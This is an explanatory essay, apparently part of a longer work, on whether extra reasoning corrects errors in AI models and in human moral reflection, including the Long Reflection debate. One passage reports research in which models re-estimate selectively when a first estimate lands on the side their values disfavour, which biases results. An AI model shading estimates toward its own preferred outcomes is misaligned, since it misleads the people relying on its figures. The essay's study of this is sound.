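Here *p* is the chance that an answer is right, and *κ* is the share of wrong answers that make the most popular mistake. Suppose *p* is 40% and *κ* is 80%. The popular mistake gets 48% of the votes, so the right answer's margin over it is −0.08, and adding votes makes the mistake more likely to win. If the wrong answers were split evenly among three options, each would get 20%, and the right answer would win with enough votes.

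Shen and Yao found that wrong answers tended to cluster, and more so in larger models and in those designed for reasoning. They also found that between 26% and 62% of the wrong answers given without reasoning were unchanged after full reasoning, depending on the test and the model.

*First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of the reflections models wrote after reaching a first answer confirmed that answer. Usually fewer than 2% of the reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one.

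A model may also judge its own earlier work poorly. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and its final answer, it chose the final one more than 95% of the time. On a test of reasoning about stories, it never chose the earlier answer when only that answer was right.

Selective checking can create bias even if each attempt is fair. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied numerical estimates for which the model's own values made one side of a threshold "good" and the other "bad". In most models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias. But models also reasoned longer when their first estimate landed on the bad side.

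Suppose each estimate is equally likely to fall on the favored or unfavored side, and a model makes a second, final estimate only if the first falls on the unfavored side. It ends on the favored side 75% of the time. All the short attempts, with one estimate, end there, but only half the long ones, with two, do. The long attempts therefore look less biased, even though the extra reasoning caused the bias.

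One remedy is to ask different models. When a model's halfway and final answers disagreed, Shen and Yao asked three other models without showing them either answer. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one test from 59% to 66%. One of the three had 70 billion parameters to Qwen3-4B's 4 billion, so some of the improvement may come from greater ability rather than independence.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

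In mathematics, a program that doesn't share the model's bias can check the model's reasoning. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released separate AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, on 23 November 2026. Among other things, the proofs show that nobody can efficiently calculate the permanent of a large table of numbers using only addition and multiplication. The permanent is a sum of products that differs from the determinant only in its plus and minus signs.

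Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof. A computer can check a Lean proof even if people find it hard to follow. OpenAI had already released a Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem, and a talk announcement in Scott Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* describes the accompanying paper as not especially readable for human mathematicians.

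Checking a proof counts as thinking, as it did for the logical inductor, but it changes what extra time can achieve. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of writing a correct proof on each independent attempt. A vote among its attempts could easily favour a popular mistake, whereas a checker needs only one success. The chance of at least one in *n* attempts is

$$1-0.999^n$$

which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 99.3% for 5,000. If the chance on each attempt were zero, no number of attempts would help, just as no evidence helps a Bayesian who gives the truth a probability of zero.

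More computation also helps models write programs and prove that the programs do what they should. In *WybeCoder* (2026), performance on this task kept improving as computation grew by several orders of magnitude.

A checker can correct errors in the reasoning without showing that the question was posed correctly. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement in its files, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. Most of the questions that He and colleagues used have no such checker. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, and an argument about values on Reddit may never have an answer that everyone accepts.

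## Humanity given a very long time to reflect

When no outside checker can settle a question, philosophers often count a belief as justified if it would survive enough careful reflection by the person who holds it. Two philosophers have proposed that humanity should spend centuries or longer reflecting before it does anything it can't undo.

### Making rules and judgments agree

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a test of this kind for induction. We should give up a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we won't change. John Rawls applied the method to ethics in 1971, and called the state in which someone's principles and judgments agree "reflective equilibrium". For example, someone may believe that doctors should always save as many lives as possible, and also that a surgeon mustn't kill a healthy patient whose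 organs would save five others. To reach reflective equilibrium, they will have to revise one of these beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes two versions of the method. In the narrow version, people only make small corrections to the judgments they started with. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they consider every plausible principle and all the arguments about it, and may reject much of what they first believed. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process.

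Richard Foley used a similar idea as a general test of rational belief. Roughly, a belief is rational for someone if, after enough reflection, they would still think the argument for it is good by their own deepest standards.

The obvious objection is that people with bizarre views can pass these tests. A gambler who thinks black is due after a run of red can make his judgment consistent with a general rule by adopting a rule that implies it. The anti-Laplacian reasoner's beliefs about its own rule were also consistent at every level. In ethics, critics give the example of someone convinced that killing people at random is a duty. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) adds people who want above all to eat bricks, or who don't care what happens to them on future Tuesdays, and accepts that some such people could be perfectly coherent.

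Defenders of reflective equilibrium have several replies:

- A view that has survived every relevant argument is usually more credible than one that hasn't faced any.
- Screening out bad judgments at the start would require standards that are themselves in dispute.
- Someone with an unshakeable commitment to random killing is like a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, whose bad conclusions don't discredit the scientific method.
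- We don't have to accept that a view is justified just because someone reached it by careful reflection. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests going through the steps they took and asking where we would have decided differently.

The first reply is right about people who find at least some of the contrary arguments persuasive. The last two defend the method by giving up the claim that it corrects every starting point. Foley also accepted that a belief could be rational in his sense and still be false.

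Reflection can even remove the judgments that could correct a bias. Rawls suggested setting aside judgments in which we have little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who also feels a faint, hesitant sympathy for equality. If he sets aside his hesitant judgments before he starts, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind. A reasoner that rounded its one-in-a-million doubt about the reversed rule down to zero would make the same mistake.

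### The same arguments in a different order

A Bayesian who conditionalizes exactly reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in, because multiplying the odds by the same numbers in any order gives the same result. But in a 2015 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

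Suppose a reader starts undecided about a claim and meets three arguments for it and three against, each of which should change the odds by a factor of 2. An exact Bayesian would finish at 50%. This reader gives full weight to her first argument and to any that supports her current leaning, but changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5 for an argument against it. If she meets the favourable arguments first, her odds rise to 8 to 1 and then fall to about 2.4 to 1, or 70%. In the reverse order, she finishes at 30%.

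Like the teacher who favoured Marta, she could correct this by thinking if she suspected it. She could work out where the opposite order would have left her and settle on the midpoint. Defenders of reflective equilibrium similarly argue that people can use psychologists' findings about order to compensate for its effects. But the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied show that reflecting on the puzzles themselves isn't enough.

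The problem is harder when people reflect on what to value. Carlsmith examines the theory that what is good, relative to you, is whatever an ideally informed and reflective version of you would value. He imagines someone who meets a fan of the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If they had met someone else, they might have acquired different values. Carlsmith suspects that the results of even ideal reflection could depend on such accidents.

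In another of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel tends to turn its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. The change looks like brainwashing to the altruist before reading the book and like insight afterwards. Carlsmith argues that asking the later self which it was doesn't help, because people who have been brainwashed may also approve of what happened to them.

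He considers two ways to save the theory. One is to hope that every reasonable way of reflecting leads to the same conclusions. The other is to accept some disagreement among a person's possible future selves, since nearly all of them would still reject a life of eating bricks. The second is more modest and easier to believe. It means that reflection can rule out some mistakes for people who start with fairly ordinary values, even if it can't determine which of the remaining options is best.

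### Security, then reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a period of reflection for humanity. *What is existential security* quotes the three phases in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then undertake a "Long Reflection", then achieve its potential. In the passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord says that people would have time to consider what they truly desire and which future would be best. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects proposals for the period's length, which range from centuries to perhaps a million years.

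The main argument for waiting is that humanity might never be able to reverse some choices, such as how to settle other galaxies. Ord has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing a significant share of what it could eventually achieve.

Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson have objected that becoming safe would require irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform, such as those about global government and changes to the human mind. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022) also raises the worry that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

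Ord says that he and MacAskill never proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ends. They would delay only radical steps, such as spreading through the galaxy or building AI far more capable than people, until humanity had assessed the risks. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill now treats the Long Reflection as one version of a broader aim, which is a society on course for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is.

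### Is time what people lack?

In 2010, Wei Dai argued that a reasoner with the universal prior might never realize that its prior is wrong. In July 2026, he made a related criticism of humanity in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Wei Dai, 2026). He objects that the name "Long Reflection" suggests people's main problem is a lack of time to think. He believes the main problem is that people are bad at thinking about these questions and don't know it.

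He lists eight flaws. People have no workable moral theory. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and they greatly overestimate their competence at both. Morality in practice is partly a competition for status, which discourages careful thought, and people rarely discuss how much they want status. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily mislead them. They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it. They also don't realize how serious and interconnected these flaws are, so they put too much faith in partial solutions.

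Wei Dai concludes that people aren't ready to build powerful AI or other extremely powerful technologies. He doubts that AI systems that sincerely helped people think, or did the thinking for them, would solve the problem. He instead proposes a "Long Self-Correction", a slow attempt to fix the flaws, though it might not succeed.

His evidence for overconfidence is thin. He cites FTX and the early plans of MIRI, an AI research institute. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and its founder had promised to give away his fortune. One commenter replied that FTX looked more like a case of fraud and bad incentives than of philosophical overconfidence, and that some people are much more competent than others. Two failures are also too few to show how often people are wrong when they feel sure.

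Disagreement is better evidence. Suppose philosophers are divided equally among three incompatible moral theories, and each is 80% sure of their own. At most a third of them can be right, so their average confidence is at least about 47 points too high. They could work this out by thinking, without knowing which theory is true. But the calculation gives them no reason to prefer one theory to another, so it would lower their confidence without bringing them closer to the right one.

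Ord is sympathetic to Wei Dai's claim that humans are bad at philosophy but isn't sure how to give it a clear meaning. We can judge a weather forecaster by comparing her forecasts with the weather, but there is no agreed record of right answers for judging philosophers. This makes the claim hard to test. It also supports Wei Dai's worry, because people who can't find out when they are wrong have little chance to improve.

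Wei Dai fears that humanity would stop reflecting early because it felt sure of the answer, even if it had more time. The students in Nairobi did much the same with their card puzzles, stopping with time to spare even though a month's income was at stake.

### Progress that nobody can explain

Wei Dai's main reason for hope is that people have "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" on these flaws over a very long time. The progress might continue if people preserve the conditions that allowed it and let nobody permanently derail it. He doesn't claim to know what those conditions are.

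Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, gives several reasons not to rely on past moral progress. Modern people judge the past by modern values, so they would tend to see history as progress wherever it led. The changes may also have had causes that won't last. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that traded with each other had reasons to conform.

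Some progress also depended on mistreated people demanding better treatment. Chickens can't do that, and people now slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Even if the process that helped human groups was reliable, it might not correct mistakes about beings that can't demand better treatment.

Forethought also doubts that longer reflection would bring people's views closer together. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close, but if they each walk 100 miles, they may end up very far apart. People may agree on moral questions today only because they haven't yet reflected very much.

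A simple calculation shows what would have to be true for more time to help. Suppose two people start together and take one-metre steps in random directions. After *n* steps, the typical distance between them (the root mean square) is

$$\sqrt{2n}$$

which is 14 metres after 100 steps and about 1,400 metres after a million. Now suppose that before each step, something moves each person 1% of the way back towards a fixed point. The typical distance between them then levels off at about 10 metres, however long they walk.

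Reflection would need a pull of this kind to bring people to agree, and the pull would have to be towards the truth. In science, experiments can provide it. Forethought thinks finding contradictions and factual mistakes isn't enough in ethics, because it would leave too many questions open. For example, two people might both come to believe that only happiness matters and still disagree about which experiences are happiest. Forethought adds that if there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, people might find them so strange that they wouldn't want to act on them.

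Ord is more optimistic. He points out that people have made great progress over the past three thousand years, often with only a few scattered thinkers free to work on these questions. He believes that if humanity removes the traps it could get stuck in and gives the process long enough, "we should get there". This record of progress is encouraging, but Forethought questions it, and neither Ord nor Wei Dai identifies what has been moving people towards the truth.

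### Which has to come first

In a comment on the post, Ord told Wei Dai that he endorsed both proposals and saw them as parts of the same thing. Wei Dai lists abilities that people would have to improve during a Long Reflection. Ord also includes gaining scientific knowledge, such as what humanity could achieve and what each route would rule out.

Ord and Wei Dai still disagree about whether humanity can make itself secure before it reflects. Ord wants to "put out the current fires" and build good defences first. Wei Dai replied that people can't be secure until they have largely finished correcting themselves, because their flaws could lead the reflection to a permanent wrong answer.

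Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also doesn't want to give the reflection a formal structure, so he is less worried that a bad design at the start would ruin it. He concedes that removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification.

Some false beliefs are hard to notice, however fast the reasoner thinks. Nora settled on a false belief about her teammate, and her results then matched her expectations exactly. A whole society in a similar state might not notice its error even after another thousand years of results.

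Extra time also gives people more chances to fall into a trap. Suppose humanity had a 1% chance in each century of settling permanently on a wrong answer. Its chance of avoiding this for 10,000 years would be

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

and its chance of avoiding it for a million years would be practically zero. A very long reflection is therefore safe only if the risk starts out extremely low or keeps falling. Ord could reply that people would learn about traps as they went, which would lower the risk. Wei Dai's point is that the early centuries would be the most dangerous, because people would still have most of their flaws.

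### Other people's blind spots

One commenter on Wei Dai's post argued that self-correction often comes from other people. A person thinking alone is unlikely to work out the best theory of ethics, but a society might do better because its members have different blind spots and can point out each other's errors.

The benefit depends on how different the blind spots are. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of overlooking a particular mistake. If 20 people examine it independently, the chance that all of them miss it is about 1%. But suppose that 30% of mistakes are ones that everyone in a culture overlooks. The chance that nobody notices a mistake is then

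$$0.30+0.70\times 0.8^{20}\approx 0.31$$

and it will never fall below 30%, however many people from that culture join in or however long they talk. The commenter worried that AI could make blind spots more alike, if a few systems with similar opinions did much of society's thinking.

The commenter also described someone who spends a hundred years looking for the prime factors of an enormous number and finds only 2 and 7. A stranger then suggests another factor, which the person can check with a single division. Later, the stranger hypnotizes the person into believing that the number is 2 × 2. Other people can point out what someone missed in a lifetime of reflection, but they can also implant errors, so a good process of reflection needs a way to tell the two apart. Another commenter replied that a number has the same factors however they are found, while the question of what to value may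 have no such fixed answer.

Agreement can also result from pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as part of its religion until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890, its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many people would call the new view an improvement, but the same kind of pressure could just as easily have led the church to adopt a bad view.

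Some philosophers look for correction from outside their profession. In a study of social disadvantage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit discussed their theory with disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised it in response. This can expose mistakes that come from philosophers' attachment to their own principles, but not mistakes that the public shares.

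People can also learn about their values from experience. The first commenter imagines a high-school student who is sure they want to be a doctor because their parents would be proud, but discovers after more than ten years of training that they hate the work. More reflection in high school might not have revealed this, but a few weeks in a hospital might have. The commenter suggests that society should likewise enter unfamiliar situations by taking a small step, seeing what happens and discussing what to do next.
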